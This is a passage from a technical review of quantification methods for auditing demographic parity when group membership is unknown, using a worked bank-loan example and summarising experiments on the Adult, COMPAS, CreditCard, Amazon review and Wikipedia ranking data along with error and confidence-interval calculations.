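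The two assumptions can give very different gaps for the same data. Suppose the attribute classifier has two calibrated scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and group 1 makes up half of the approved survey respondents and half of the rejected ones. Among the bank's 4,000 approved applicants, 30% get the high score. Among its 6,000 rejected applicants, 50% do, the same share as in the survey.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift within decisions |
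|---|---|---|
| Group 1 members among the 1,200 approved with a high score | 960 | 533 |
| Group 1 members among the 2,800 approved with a low score | 560 | 133 |
| Prevalence among approved | 38.0% | 16.7% |
| Prevalence among rejected | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Approval rate of group 1 | 33.6% | 18.2% |
| Approval rate of group 0 | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Demographic parity gap | −0.116 | −0.344 |

Under covariate shift, 80% of the approved applicants with a high score belong to group 1, as in the survey. Under label shift within decisions, 80% of group 1's approved members have a high score, also as in the survey. Both columns match every number the bank can observe. With a million applicants in the same proportions, the two gaps would still be −0.116 and −0.344.

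The reason the labelled sample differs from the deployed population can make either label shift or covariate shift more plausible. González and colleagues relate label shift to problems where the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift to problems where the features cause the class. A person's ethnic group can influence where they live and work, but changing jobs does not change their ethnic group, so label shift is more plausible when the groups' shares have changed over time. When the populations differ because of who answered a survey, people's reasons for answering matter more than the causal direction.

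Response may also depend on both features and group. If older people answer twice as often as younger ones, and members of group 1 answer half as often as others of the same age, the result is factorizable joint shift. Tasche's papers describe this as a covariate shift and a label shift one after the other. Assuming only this kind of shift is not enough to estimate prevalence. Tasche's 2023 paper reports that with two groups, any prevalence between 0 and 1 is compatible with the observed features. The bank would need further information, such as how much group membership affects response.

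### Why covariate shift needs all the features

If all features together have the same distribution within each group in the labelled sample and the deployed population, so does any summary of them, including a crude yes-or-no label. Label shift therefore still holds when the bank discards information, which is why the adjusted count can work with a weak classifier.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that covariate shift lacks this robustness. Suppose that, in the labelled sample, half the people who score 0.8 have a 0.95 chance of belonging to group 1 and the other half have a 0.65 chance. If the second type makes up three-quarters of the applicants who score 0.8, the average chance among those applicants is 0.725. The classifier still gives them all 0.8, so the probabilistic count is too high, even though the chance of belonging to group 1 hasn't changed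 for people with identical features. Tasche proves that a summary of the features is safe for every covariate shift only if it retains all the information the original features contain about group membership.

The bank therefore cannot simplify the problem by dropping features from its attribute classifier, unless the remaining features make them uninformative. It also needs survey respondents who cover the full range of its applicants' features. If nobody under 25 answered, the survey gives no direct evidence about which groups applicants under 25 belong to. Even a few such respondents may not be enough, because a classifier that fits most respondents well can be badly wrong for most applicants.

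Tasche (2023) suggests a cross-check that does not use predicted probabilities. The bank weights the survey respondents to match the deployed stratum's distribution of features, then calculates group 1's share of the total weight. For the approved applicants above, high scorers get a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 and low scorers get 1.4. High scorers in group 1 make up 40% of respondents and low scorers in group 1 make up 10%, so the estimate is 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 1.4 = 0.38, the same as the probabilistic count. If the two estimates differed, the probabilities or weights would probably be badly estimated. Agreement is not evidence that covariate shift holds, since both calculations assume it.

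González and colleagues also compared the methods under covariate shift by changing the mix of book and electronics reviews. The table shows average errors in percentage points when half of the training reviews were positive.

| Training and test reviews | Positive in test | PCC | Adjusted count | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same product mix | 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Electronics, then books | 50% | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
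| Same product mix | 25% | 10.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Electronics, then books | 25% | 8.5 | 6.9 | 13.3 |

The probabilistic count did best when only the product mix changed. But in those tests the share of positive reviews was the same as in training, so reusing the training share would have produced no error. When the share fell to 25% and the product mix stayed the same, the probabilistic count was by far the worst of the three methods. When the most extreme change in product mix was added, no method was reliable. With a smaller change in product mix, EM again beat the probabilistic count.

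### What tests of the assumption can show

Some data contradict label shift. Under label shift within decisions, only the groups' shares can change, so the score distribution in each deployed stratum must be a mixture of the two groups' distributions in the matching part of the survey. In the example with the optional occupation question, 25% of each group's respondents had the middle score, so 25% of any mixture would have it too, but 50% of the applicants had it. If the survey is large enough to rule out chance, the bank can reject label shift.

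Comparing adjusted counts at different score cutoffs reveals the same problem. Labelling only the high scorers as group 1 gave an adjusted count of 8.9%. Labelling the middle scorers as group 1 too raises the plain count to 69%, the true positive rate to 85% and the false positive rate to 40%, which gives an adjusted count of 64.4%. EM's estimate was still exactly right in this example, so a failed test does not always mean a wrong estimate.

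The bank can also test label shift in the whole population by treating the audited model's decision as if it were an attribute label. In the survey with uneven response, the model approved 25% of group 1's respondents and 50% of group 0's, compared with 40% of all applicants. The adjusted count is (0.40 − 0.50) ÷ (0.25 − 0.50), which puts 40% of applicants in group 1, whereas the attribute classifier gives 28%. This disagreement shows that the survey's group rates do not apply to the applicants, so the bank should not report the survey's gap of −0.25 as the applicants' gap.

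Another check, from Tasche's 2023 paper, does not detect the problem here. It compares the adjusted count for everyone with the total from separate adjusted counts in each stratum. The two must agree if label shift holds in the whole population. Both are 28%, because the attribute classifier happens to have the same error rates in both strata.

A test can also pass for less accidental reasons. With a two-valued label, any plain count between the false positive rate and the true positive rate fits some mixture of the groups. After incomes rose in group 1, the plain counts were 30.9% and 36.4%, both between 20% and 70%, even though label shift within decisions no longer held. Fewer patterns fit when there are many distinct scores instead of two. But even a perfect fit would show only that some mixture of the survey's groups has the same features as the applicants, not that the applicants' actual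 groups have the survey's distributions.

Covariate shift is even harder to test. As long as an applicant's features occur in the survey, the bank can give the applicant the same probability of belonging to group 1 as respondents with those features, and the result always fits. Tasche's 2023 paper accordingly treats the choice between label shift and covariate shift as impossible to make from the data alone, and González and colleagues know of no general way to identify the type of shift reliably.

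If the features have the same distribution in a deployed stratum as in the matching part of the survey, and the classifier can tell the groups apart, both assumptions give the survey's own prevalence. This is why both columns above put the prevalence among rejected applicants at 50%. The bank can check whether the distributions match without any group labels. If they match in both strata, the probabilistic count, the adjusted count and EM should all give about the same gap.

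If the features differ, the bank needs to know the groups of some applicants. In the example with two answers, a random sample of 50 approved applicants with the high score would contain about 40 members of group 1 under covariate shift and about 22 under label shift within decisions.

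## What the experiments found

Researchers can test these methods on data that record everyone's group. They hide the deployed population's groups from the estimator, then compare the estimated gap with the true one. Fabris and colleagues ran more than 700,000 such tests, and their results are the most direct evidence on how well the adjusted count and EM measure demographic parity.

### Three data sets and five tests

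| | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | US population survey, 1994 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | Customers of a Taiwanese bank, 2005 |
| People | 45,222 | 5,278 | 30,000 |
| Features | 84 | 6 | 81 |
| Group 1 | Men (67.5%) | White defendants (39.8%) | Men (39.6%) |
| Favourable prediction | Income above $50,000 | No new offence within two years | No default next month |

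For each data set, Fabris and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the outcome and audited it in place of a real deployed system, treating its favourable predictions as approvals. They left the "relationship" field out of the Adult data because the values "husband" and "wife" come close to revealing a person's sex.

They divided each data set into three equal parts with the same mix of groups and outcomes. One part trained the audited model, another was the auxiliary sample and the third was the deployed population. The parts then swapped roles until they had tried every arrangement, and the whole procedure ran on five random divisions. Each of the five tests changed one thing:

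- group 1's prevalence among the approved or the rejected in the deployed population;
- the same prevalence in the auxiliary sample;
- the size of the auxiliary sample;
- the link between group and outcome in the audited model's training data, through the choice of people to include;
- the same link, through changes to people's recorded outcomes.

The figures below are mean absolute errors, the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. An error of 0.10 is ten percentage points. Unless stated otherwise, the attribute classifier was also a logistic regression.

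The comparison also includes HDy, which finds the mix of the two groups' score histograms that best matches the deployed stratum's histogram. A baseline method assumes no change and reuses the auxiliary sample's prevalence in each stratum, without using the deployed population's features.

### When the deployed population changes

In the first test, Fabris and colleagues drew 500 approved and 500 rejected people from the deployed part. They varied group 1's share of one of these two strata from 0% to 100% and left the other unchanged. On the Adult dataset, the true gap ranged from −0.7 to 0.9, while the gap in the auxiliary sample stayed at about 0.3.

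| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change assumed | 0.397 | 0.349 | 0.334 |
| Plain count | 0.382 | 0.541 | 0.345 |
| Probabilistic count | 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.325 |
| Adjusted count | 0.103 | 0.495 | 0.341 |
| PACC | 0.061 | 0.252 | 0.259 |
| HDy | 0.110 | 0.267 | 0.251 |
| EM | 0.055 | 0.169 | 0.190 |

EM had the lowest error on all three data sets. On Adult the corrected methods had little bias, as the theory predicts under label shift within decisions, and differed mainly in the spread of their estimates. The two uncorrected counts varied less but were biased towards the auxiliary sample's prevalence. Men were a large majority of the approved in that sample, so these counts usually overestimated the number of men among the approved and overstated the gap in men's favour.

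EM was the best method, but it came within 0.1 of the true gap in only 39% of the estimates on COMPAS and 33% on CreditCard, compared with 85% on Adult. The features in COMPAS and CreditCard are less predictive of the protected attribute, which also explains why the probabilistic count did hardly better there than assuming that prevalence hadn't changed from the auxiliary sample. A classifier that learns little from the features gives almost everyone a probability close to the auxiliary sample's prevalence, so the average of those probabilities is close to it too.

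On COMPAS, the adjusted count did much worse than the uncorrected probabilistic count. The adjusted count divides by a number that is small when the classifier barely separates the groups. In a stratum of 500 people, chance alone typically moves a plain count near one half by about 2 percentage points, and dividing by 0.1 would turn this into about 20. Errors in the measured rates add to this. PACC has the same problem, but it uses probabilities, which carry more information than labels, and its error was about half that of the adjusted count.

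All the methods performed poorly when everyone rejected was a man. On the Adult dataset, women then made up less than a tenth of the deployed population, so a small error in estimating their number produced a large error in their estimated approval rate.

### When the auxiliary sample is skewed and small

The second test applied the shift to the labelled data instead, as happens when survey response is uneven. It also cut the auxiliary sample to 1,000 people, 500 for each decision. The first test had used about 15,000 on Adult.

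EM again had the lowest errors, at 0.081 on Adult, 0.160 on COMPAS and 0.171 on CreditCard. The adjusted count's errors were 0.159, 0.469 and 0.535. On CreditCard, an auditor would have done far better to assume the survey's prevalences hadn't changed, which gave an error of 0.210, than to apply the adjusted count. PACC did almost as badly as the adjusted count there, with an error of 0.512.

Some individual errors were much larger than the averages. On Adult, the adjusted count's errors ranged from −1.3 to 0.7. The true gap was 0.3, so these correspond to estimates of −1 and +1, the most extreme values possible. Such errors came mostly from samples with very few members of one group in a stratum, where one of the error rates was estimated from only a few people.

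EM's advantage also depended on the attribute classifier. Fabris and colleagues repeated their tests with a support vector machine (SVM), whose raw scores are not probabilities, and converted the scores with Platt scaling. The results changed little on Adult. But on CreditCard with a skewed auxiliary sample, EM's error rose from 0.171 to 0.445, while the probabilistic count's error rose only from 0.204 to 0.209. On COMPAS, EM's error rose from 0.160 to 0.297, which was worse than assuming no change. Poor calibration is a likely cause, since EM treats the scores as accurate probabilities and 500 people is a small sample for both training the classifier and fitting the conversion.

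### When nothing has changed

In the third test, the auxiliary sample and the deployed population had the same mix of groups and decisions. Only the sample's size varied, from 1,000 people up to a third of the data set. These are the average errors over all sizes:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | CreditCard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change assumed | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| Plain count | 0.120 | 0.353 | 0.177 |
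| Probabilistic count | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Adjusted count | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.337 |
| PACC | 0.055 | 0.265 | 0.299 |
| HDy | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.057 |
| EM | 0.025 | 0.135 | 0.053 |

Assuming no change works best here because the assumption is true. The probabilistic count does equally well because its probabilities are calibrated for a population just like the deployed one. Every correction adds noise by estimating a shift that doesn't exist. On CreditCard, the adjusted count's error was nearly twice that of the plain count it was supposed to correct.

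These figures give a rough idea of how large a shift has to be before EM is worth using. An auditor who assumes no change makes an error about as large as the change in the gap itself. On COMPAS, EM's average error was 0.135 even without a shift, so the gap would have to change by roughly that much before EM became the better choice. On Adult, a change of two or three percentage points would be enough. The auditor can observe whether the features have shifted, but not how much the gap has changed.

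The last two tests kept the auxiliary sample and the deployed population similar and changed the audited model. Fabris and colleagues cut its training set to 500 people and varied how strongly a favourable outcome was associated with belonging to group 1, which produced models with very different demographic parity gaps. At one extreme, everyone in group 1 had the favourable outcome and nobody in group 0 did.

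The main methods ranked much as they had in the third test. When the training data had altered outcomes, the probabilistic count's errors were 0.008 on Adult, 0.027 on COMPAS and 0.011 on CreditCard, while EM's were 0.014, 0.115 and 0.056. The plain count's error was 0.151 on Adult and grew with the gap. It exaggerated large gaps in both directions, as Chen and colleagues had described.

Fabris and colleagues state in their abstract that quantification outperforms earlier approaches in the five tests. EM with logistic regression beat the plain count every time. But the probabilistic count, which they acknowledge is also an earlier approach, beat EM on every data set in the three tests without a shift between the labelled people and those the deployed model is used on. They recommend EM for its balanced performance across all the tests, and this recommendation makes most sense for an auditor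 who expects a substantial shift or knows little about the shift.

### A fairness-aware model and a single quantifier

An organisation may have group labels when training a model but lose access to them after deployment. To represent this case, Fabris and colleagues replaced the audited logistic regression with a decision tree trained for both accuracy and demographic parity. Training used group membership to adjust the penalty for each prediction, but the finished tree did not need group membership to make predictions. The average gap fell from 0.158 to 0.017.

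They then shifted the deployed population as in the first test. The plain and probabilistic counts were again biased, and the other methods again had low errors, so these methods also work on the decisions of a fairness-aware model. The test doesn't show that they can confirm a gap as small as 0.017, because the resampling had made the true gaps large again. Even with no shift, EM's average error on Adult was 0.025 for the ordinary model.

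Fabris and colleagues also tested whether the audit needs separate quantifiers for the approved and the rejected. Keeping two is a burden because the organisation must retrain both whenever it updates the audited model. They trained one quantifier on the whole auxiliary sample and applied it to each deployed stratum.

The accuracy of the probabilistic count hardly changed, and improved slightly when the auxiliary sample was small, because the single classifier was trained on twice as many people. PACC and EM became much less accurate, sometimes less accurate than the plain count, because a correction estimated from everyone fits neither stratum.

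The experiment removed the separate classifiers and the separate corrections at the same time, so it does not show whether one shared classifier with a separate correction for each decision would do as well as the full procedure. That arrangement would make better use of a small survey.

### How realistic the shifts were

The resampling in the first two tests favours the adjusted count and EM, because it produces the label shift within decisions that both methods require. The errors above come from small samples and weak classifiers. A survey whose respondents differ from the applicants in other ways would add an error that these tests could not measure.

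The shifts were also extreme. A stratum rarely goes from mostly men to no men, yet the averages give such cases as much weight as mild ones. This makes the baseline and the uncorrected counts look worse than they would after a typical year's change. González and colleagues mention the same criticism of quantification experiments in general. The alternative is to use dated records, in which prevalence varies naturally over time, but they note that such data sets are rare, often yield too few test samples and sometimes contain little shift.

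The labelled and unlabelled people also came from the same data set, with every feature recorded in the same way. A bank that combines a voluntary survey with its application records may not have that advantage.

Each attribute had only two values, so the COMPAS experiments excluded every defendant not labelled African-American or Caucasian. The data were between about 10 and 30 years old when the study appeared. Their age matters more for the size of the errors than for the comparison between methods. The accuracy of every estimate depends on links such as the one between occupation and sex, which has probably changed since 1994.

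### Other kinds of shift

González and colleagues used Amazon reviews, which are very different from loan applications, to create several kinds of shift under controlled conditions. Their first experiment tested pure label shift, with 5,000 training reviews and test samples of 500. The table gives the average error in the estimated share of positive reviews, in percentage points, with upward and downward shifts of the same size combined.

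| Change in share of positive reviews | Plain count | Probabilistic count | Adjusted count | PACC | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 11.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 30 points | 9.2 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 60 points | 21.3 | 21.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

EM is again the most accurate of these methods under label shift, this time on data where the text of a review is quite informative about its class. The probabilistic count has an error of 11.1 points even without any shift. This error must come mainly from very unbalanced training sets, because it was only about 1 point in other tests without shift, where 25%, 50% or 75% of the reviews were positive.

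The adjusted count occasionally failed badly here too, when only 2% of the training reviews belonged to one of the classes. Among its 100 worst estimates, 46 had a denominator below 0.05 and 36 needed clipping. González and colleagues report that without these extreme cases the adjusted count's average error would have been close to PACC's. An auditor can catch many of these failures by checking the denominator before trusting the result.

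In the covariate shift tests described earlier, the probabilistic count did best when only the product mix changed, but EM could do better when the share of positive reviews changed too. When half the training reviews but only a quarter of the test reviews were positive, and the mix of books and electronics changed by 50 points, EM was off by about 2 points and the probabilistic count by 10 to 12.

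González and colleagues also tested concept shift, in which the meaning of the class changes. For example, reviews with three or more stars might count as positive in training, but only those with four or more in the test. An audit would face the same problem if the survey recorded ancestry while the auditor wanted to know how people identify their own race. Every method became less accurate as the two definitions moved apart, because the new definition can't be inferred from the unlabelled data.

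Concept shift can make a poor method look good. In one experiment, half the training reviews and three-quarters of the test reviews were positive. When "positive" was defined the same way in both sets, the probabilistic count was about 15 points too low and EM was nearly right. When the test set used a stricter definition, the classifier labelled too many reviews as positive, which cancelled part of the probabilistic count's error. González and colleagues call such improvements accidental. They found no method that stayed accurate under every kind of shift they tried.

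### Search rankings and more than two groups

Jaenich and colleagues extended the approach to attributes with several values. They used 6.5 million English Wikipedia articles and 97 search queries from a public competition on fair ranking. They grouped the articles by geographic location, gender and the age of the topic.

The test of query-specific corrections ran as follows:

1. Split the collection in half and treat one half as unlabelled.
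2. Train an attribute classifier on 500 labelled articles per group.
3. Set aside other labelled articles as a correction pool, with 10,000 articles in the main tests.
4. For each query, retrieve the top 1,000 articles from the pool and from the unlabelled half.
5. Learn the correction from the retrieved labelled articles, keeping at most 200 per group, and apply it to the unlabelled ones.

The limit of 200 made the groups' shares differ between the labelled and unlabelled articles. Without it, the two halves would have been so alike that the test would have been too easy.

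The quantity to estimate was a fairness score for each ranking:

fairness score = Σ [KL(**p**ₖ ‖ **r**) ÷ log₂ *k*] ÷ Σ [1 ÷ log₂ *k*]

Here **p**ₖ lists the groups' shares among the top *k* results, **r** lists their shares among all relevant articles, and the sums run over *k* = 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The logarithm gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where users look most.

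Jaenich and colleagues compared PACC with KDEy, a quantifier that fits a mix of the groups' smoothed score distributions to the unlabelled scores. The version they used chooses the mix by maximum likelihood, as EM does, but it estimates each group's score distribution from the labelled articles and so does not need calibrated probabilities. The "no correction" baseline in the table uses the groups' shares among the labelled articles retrieved for the same query. The figures are average absolute errors in the fairness score.

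| Attribute | No correction | Plain count | PACC | KDEy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic location | 0.188 | 0.212 | 0.298 | 0.132 |
| Gender | 0.305 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.037 |
| Age of topic | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.285 | 0.129 |

KDEy was the most accurate method for every attribute. PACC was less accurate than the plain count for two of the three attributes, possibly because it had too few labelled articles to measure its table of averages well. But PACC was consistently better than the plain count when Jaenich and colleagues compared the two on relative error in the groups' shares. Relative error divides the error in each group's estimated share by the true share, so it gives small groups more weight. A method can therefore estimate shares well and still do badly on a fairness score computed from them, so an auditor should compare methods on the measure the audit will report.

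With only two groups per attribute, such as articles about Africa against all others, the methods differed less. On a simpler score that compares one group's share with its target, KDEy's errors were 0.012 for location, 0.011 for gender and 0.017 for age of topic, compared with 0.013, 0.014 and 0.025 for the plain count. None of these differences was statistically significant. The classifiers were accurate enough here that the plain count needed little correction. KDEy also had lower errors than a 2022 method that corrects the fairness score instead of the shares and handles only two groups.

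The accuracy of the corrected methods PACC and KDEy stayed fairly stable for the top 100 results as the pool of labelled articles grew from 10,000 to 3.25 million. The uncorrected shares became much more accurate, because the labelled articles came to resemble the unlabelled ones. A pool of 10,000 labelled items may therefore be enough to audit rankings, although that is still ten times the size of the bank's survey.

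These results support using a separate correction for each selected set and show that quantification can work with several groups. They give a bank less guidance on which quantifier to choose. Jaenich and colleagues did not test EM, and Fabris and colleagues did not test KDEy, so neither study compares the two.

### Evidence from systems in use

A limited search found no field tests from 2025 or 2026 that applied the adjusted count or EM to a live decision system and checked the estimated gap against recorded groups. The evidence for using these two methods to measure demographic parity therefore comes from simulated audits.

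Measurement systems built for practical use can rely on probabilities without such a correction. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes one that combines BISG probabilities of each member's race with data on how the system being measured performs for that member. To avoid assigning anyone to a single category, its designers adapted the usual formulas for comparing groups to accept probabilities. Their approach is therefore closest to the probabilistic count.

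*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) confirms with data on real people how wrong plain counts can be. It compares name-based predictions with the self-reported race of 19,998 voters. WRU, a software package for predicting race, labelled 82.0% of Black voters as White when it had only their surnames. The language model Haiku often gave no label, leaving 75.0% of Black voters unlabelled but only 18.2% of Hispanic voters. From equal numbers of each, it would label more than three times as many Hispanic voters as Black voters, so a count of labelled people alone would badly distort the groups' shares. An adjusted count could treat "no label" as another output if the auditor knew how often it occurs in each group.

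## How large the error is, and when to report a range

A bank auditing its own model can't measure the error directly, as researchers testing these methods can, because it has no record of each applicant's group. It has to work out how wrong its estimate could be. Its survey may be too small to measure the attribute classifier's error rates precisely, or the rates may be right for the respondents but wrong for the applicants. Many different demographic parity gaps may also fit the bank's data equally well, in which case more data of the same kind would not help.

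### Sampling error in the adjusted count

Write *c* for the plain count in a decision stratum, *t* for the attribute classifier's true positive rate, *f* for its false positive rate and *p* for the prevalence. The adjusted count is *p* = (*c* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*), and a small error in any of the three measured quantities shifts it:

| Error of size *e* in | Change in the estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
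| Plain count | *e* ÷ (*t* − *f*) |
| True positive rate | −*p* × *e* ÷ (*t* − *f*) |
| False positive rate | −(1 − *p*) × *e* ÷ (*t* − *f*) |

The plain count comes from the applicants, the true positive rate from labelled members of group 1 and the false positive rate from labelled non-members. If these are different people, the errors are independent and their variances add up:

variance ≈ [*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *p*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] ÷ (*t* − *f*)²

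Here *n* is the number of applicants in the stratum, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of labelled members and non-members with the same decision. Edwards and colleagues give this formula and credit it to Rogan and Gladen.

Suppose the approved part of the bank's survey contains 40 members of group 1 and 360 non-members, as in the survey with uneven response rates. The classifier's error rates are again 0.7 and 0.2, and it labels 25% of the 4,000 approved applicants as members of group 1.

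| Source of error | Term in the formula | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count, 4,000 applicants | 0.000047 | 10% |
| True positive rate, 40 members | 0.000053 | 11% |
| False positive rate, 360 non-members | 0.000360 | 78% |

The terms add up to 0.00046. Dividing by 0.5² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.043. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the interval around the 10% estimate is 1.6% to 18.4%. If the prevalence among rejected applicants is exactly 40%, the gap lies between about −0.50 and −0.24.

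The bank also has to estimate the prevalence among rejected applicants. With 120 labelled members and 360 non-members among the rejected respondents, the standard error of that estimate is 0.044. Near the true values, an error of one percentage point in the prevalence among the approved moves the gap by about 1.5 points, and the same error among the rejected moves it by about 0.7 points the other way. Combining the two errors gives the gap a standard error of 0.072 and a 95% interval from about −0.50 to −0.22. The bank can be fairly confident that its model approves group 1 less often, but it can't tell whether the difference is 25 points or 45.

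The HIV survey described by Edwards and colleagues has the same weakness. Their corrected prevalence of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the false positive rate, which the validation study estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

### What narrows the interval

The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for. These are the standard errors of the prevalence among approved applicants when one thing changes at a time:

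| Change | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 |
| Unlimited number of applicants | 4.1 |
| Twice as many survey respondents | 3.2 |
| Four times as many survey respondents | 2.4 |
| Better classifier (*t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1) | 2.4 |
| Weaker classifier (*t* = 0.55, *f* = 0.35) | 12.6 |

Adding more applicants barely reduces the error, because the survey accounts for 90% of the variance. Moderately improving the classifier reduces the error as much as quadrupling the survey's sample size.

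A correction can address the bias from an inaccurate classifier, but the variance of the prevalence estimate still depends on the classifier's accuracy. Quantification researchers have disagreed about whether a more accurate classifier is worth the effort. Forman argued that, with a correction, classifiers too inaccurate for labelling individuals can be used to estimate prevalence. Tasche's 2021 paper shows that accuracy affects the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate that EM computes. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's predicted probability and their actual membership (1 or 0). In the variance formula given for EM, the variance of the updated probabilities equals *p*(1 − *p*) minus the Brier score.

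A lower Brier score means better predictions and a smaller variance. If the classifier gives everyone the same probability, the best possible Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variance becomes infinite. For 100 unlabelled people with a true prevalence of 20%, and assuming an unlimited labelled sample, Tasche calculates a standard deviation of 20 percentage points when the classifier's AUC is 0.64, 10 points at 0.76 and 5 points at 0.96. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

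*Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* reports simulations that also include small labelled samples. The table gives the average width of a 90% interval in percentage points, again with a true prevalence of 20%.

| Labelled people | Unlabelled people | AUC | Adjusted count | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 500 | 0.96 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Unlimited | 500 | 0.76 | 19.1 | 15.1 |
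| 100, of whom 33 members | 50 | 0.96 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
| 100, of whom 67 members | 50 | 0.76 | 66.7 | 47.1 |

With small samples and a weak classifier, even the maximum likelihood interval covers nearly half of all possible values, and the study calls the task "rather hopeless". Of the methods compared, the basic adjusted count generally gave the widest intervals, while maximum likelihood and PACC gave some of the narrowest.

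### Bootstrap intervals

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. This assumption fails near 0% and 100%, where the interval can include impossible values. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes Rogan and Gladen's version as known to perform poorly for this reason. Several alternatives in the same paper avoid the normal approximation but treat the classifier's error rates as exactly known.

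Treating the rates as known makes the intervals much too narrow when the labelled sample is small. In one test from the simulations above, with 100 labelled and 500 unlabelled people, 90% intervals were calculated as if the labelled sample contained no error. Only 64% to 75% of them contained the true prevalence, depending on the method. Accounting for that error nearly doubled the average width of the adjusted count's interval, from 8.1 to 15.1 points.

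The bootstrap includes both sources of error by imitating the sampling. For the gap, the bank would

1. draw a new survey from the existing one, choosing respondents at random with replacement and keeping the number in each combination of group and decision fixed;
2. draw new sets of 4,000 approved and 6,000 rejected applicants in the same way;
3. recalculate the error rates, both prevalences and the gap;
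4. repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

These steps keep the trained classifier fixed, but a different survey would have produced a different classifier. The procedure in *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) therefore retrains the classifier in every round. Retraining takes longer and rules out some of the more accurate bootstrap intervals, because they need a second layer of resampling inside each round. A bank that retrains with cross-validation should keep all copies of a respondent in the same subset; otherwise it will test the classifier on people used to train it.

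Error adjusted bootstrapping, a shortcut proposed by Daughton and Paul, can fail under label shift. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* tested it on samples with a true prevalence of 20%. The method's nominal 90% intervals contained the sample's actual share of members at least 93% of the time when 33% of the labelled people were members, but at most 22% of the time when 67% were.

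The same study examined whether an auditor needs different intervals for the actual applicants and for the wider population they might represent. The bank wants to know about its 10,000 actual applicants, so chance variation in how many members of group 1 applied does not matter. Leaving it out only reduces the standard error among the approved from 0.0429 to 0.0426. Ordinary confidence intervals were also generally good enough in the study's simulations.

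### Bayesian intervals

Ziegler and Czyż's Bayesian version of the adjusted count considers every combination of prevalence and error rates and weights each by how well it explains the data. For the approved stratum, the data are six counts. The classifier labelled 28 of the 40 member respondents as group 1 and missed 12. It mislabelled 72 of the 360 non-members and was right about 288. It put 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 3,000 in group 0. The weight of a combination is proportional to

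prior × *t*²⁸(1 − *t*)¹² × *f*⁷²(1 − *f*)²⁸⁸ × *c*¹⁰⁰⁰(1 − *c*)³⁰⁰⁰, with *c* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

The prior describes the bank's beliefs before it saw the data, and a flat prior treats all values as equally plausible. A computer draws many combinations in proportion to their weights. The middle 95% of the drawn prevalences form a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right. No draw can have a negative prevalence, so the interval needs no clipping. To get an interval for the gap, the bank pairs draws from the two strata and puts each pair into the formula for the group rates.

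*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* extends this approach from two labels to several ranges of scores. Its method, Precise Quantifier, usually divides the scores into eight bins, each with the same number of labelled people. It then estimates how each group is spread over the bins and what mixture of the groups explains the unlabelled scores. Bins with equal numbers of people proved safer than bins of equal width, because shifting all the scores upwards did not affect their results. Using 16 or 32 bins added little precision and sometimes made the intervals too narrow.

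In simulations, Precise Quantifier gave narrower intervals than every other method tested, including bootstrapped EM, once the labelled sample was more than half the size of the unlabelled one. The bank has only one approved respondent for every ten approved applicants, so it would probably gain little by using Precise Quantifier instead of bootstrapped EM. On two sets of product and film reviews with 250 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, EM's intervals were at least as narrow as Precise Quantifier's.

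### When the error rates do not carry over

All these intervals assume that the classifier's error rates are the same for respondents and applicants with the same group and decision. Suppose instead that the rates among the applicants are *t*′ and *f*′, while the bank still corrects with *t* and *f* from the survey. The plain count is then *pt*′ + (1 − *p*)*f*′. Putting this into the correction and subtracting *p* gives the bias:

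bias = [*p* × (*t*′ − *t*) + (1 − *p*) × (*f*′ − *f*)] ÷ (*t* − *f*)

For example, when incomes rose in group 1, the true positive rate among approved applicants was 0.8 instead of the assumed 0.7, and the true prevalence was 18.2%. The bias was 0.182 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 3.6 percentage points, so the adjusted count was 21.8%.

When the group is a minority, a change in the false positive rate usually biases the estimate more than an equal change in the true positive rate, because it applies to the larger number of people outside the group. If the false positive rate is 0.15 among the bank's approved applicants but 0.20 in the survey, the bias is 0.9 × (−0.05) ÷ 0.5 = −0.09. The bank would estimate the prevalence at 1% instead of 10%, and the gap at −0.507 instead of −0.357. The error in the prevalence is about twice its standard error. A larger survey would not reduce this error, and would make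 the wrong estimate look more certain.

The bank cannot measure *t*′ and *f*′ without knowing some applicants' groups, but it can do a sensitivity analysis by recalculating the gap for a range of plausible rates. The table keeps the observed plain count of 25%, the true positive rate of 0.7 and the prevalence of 40% among the rejected, and varies only the false positive rate among the approved.

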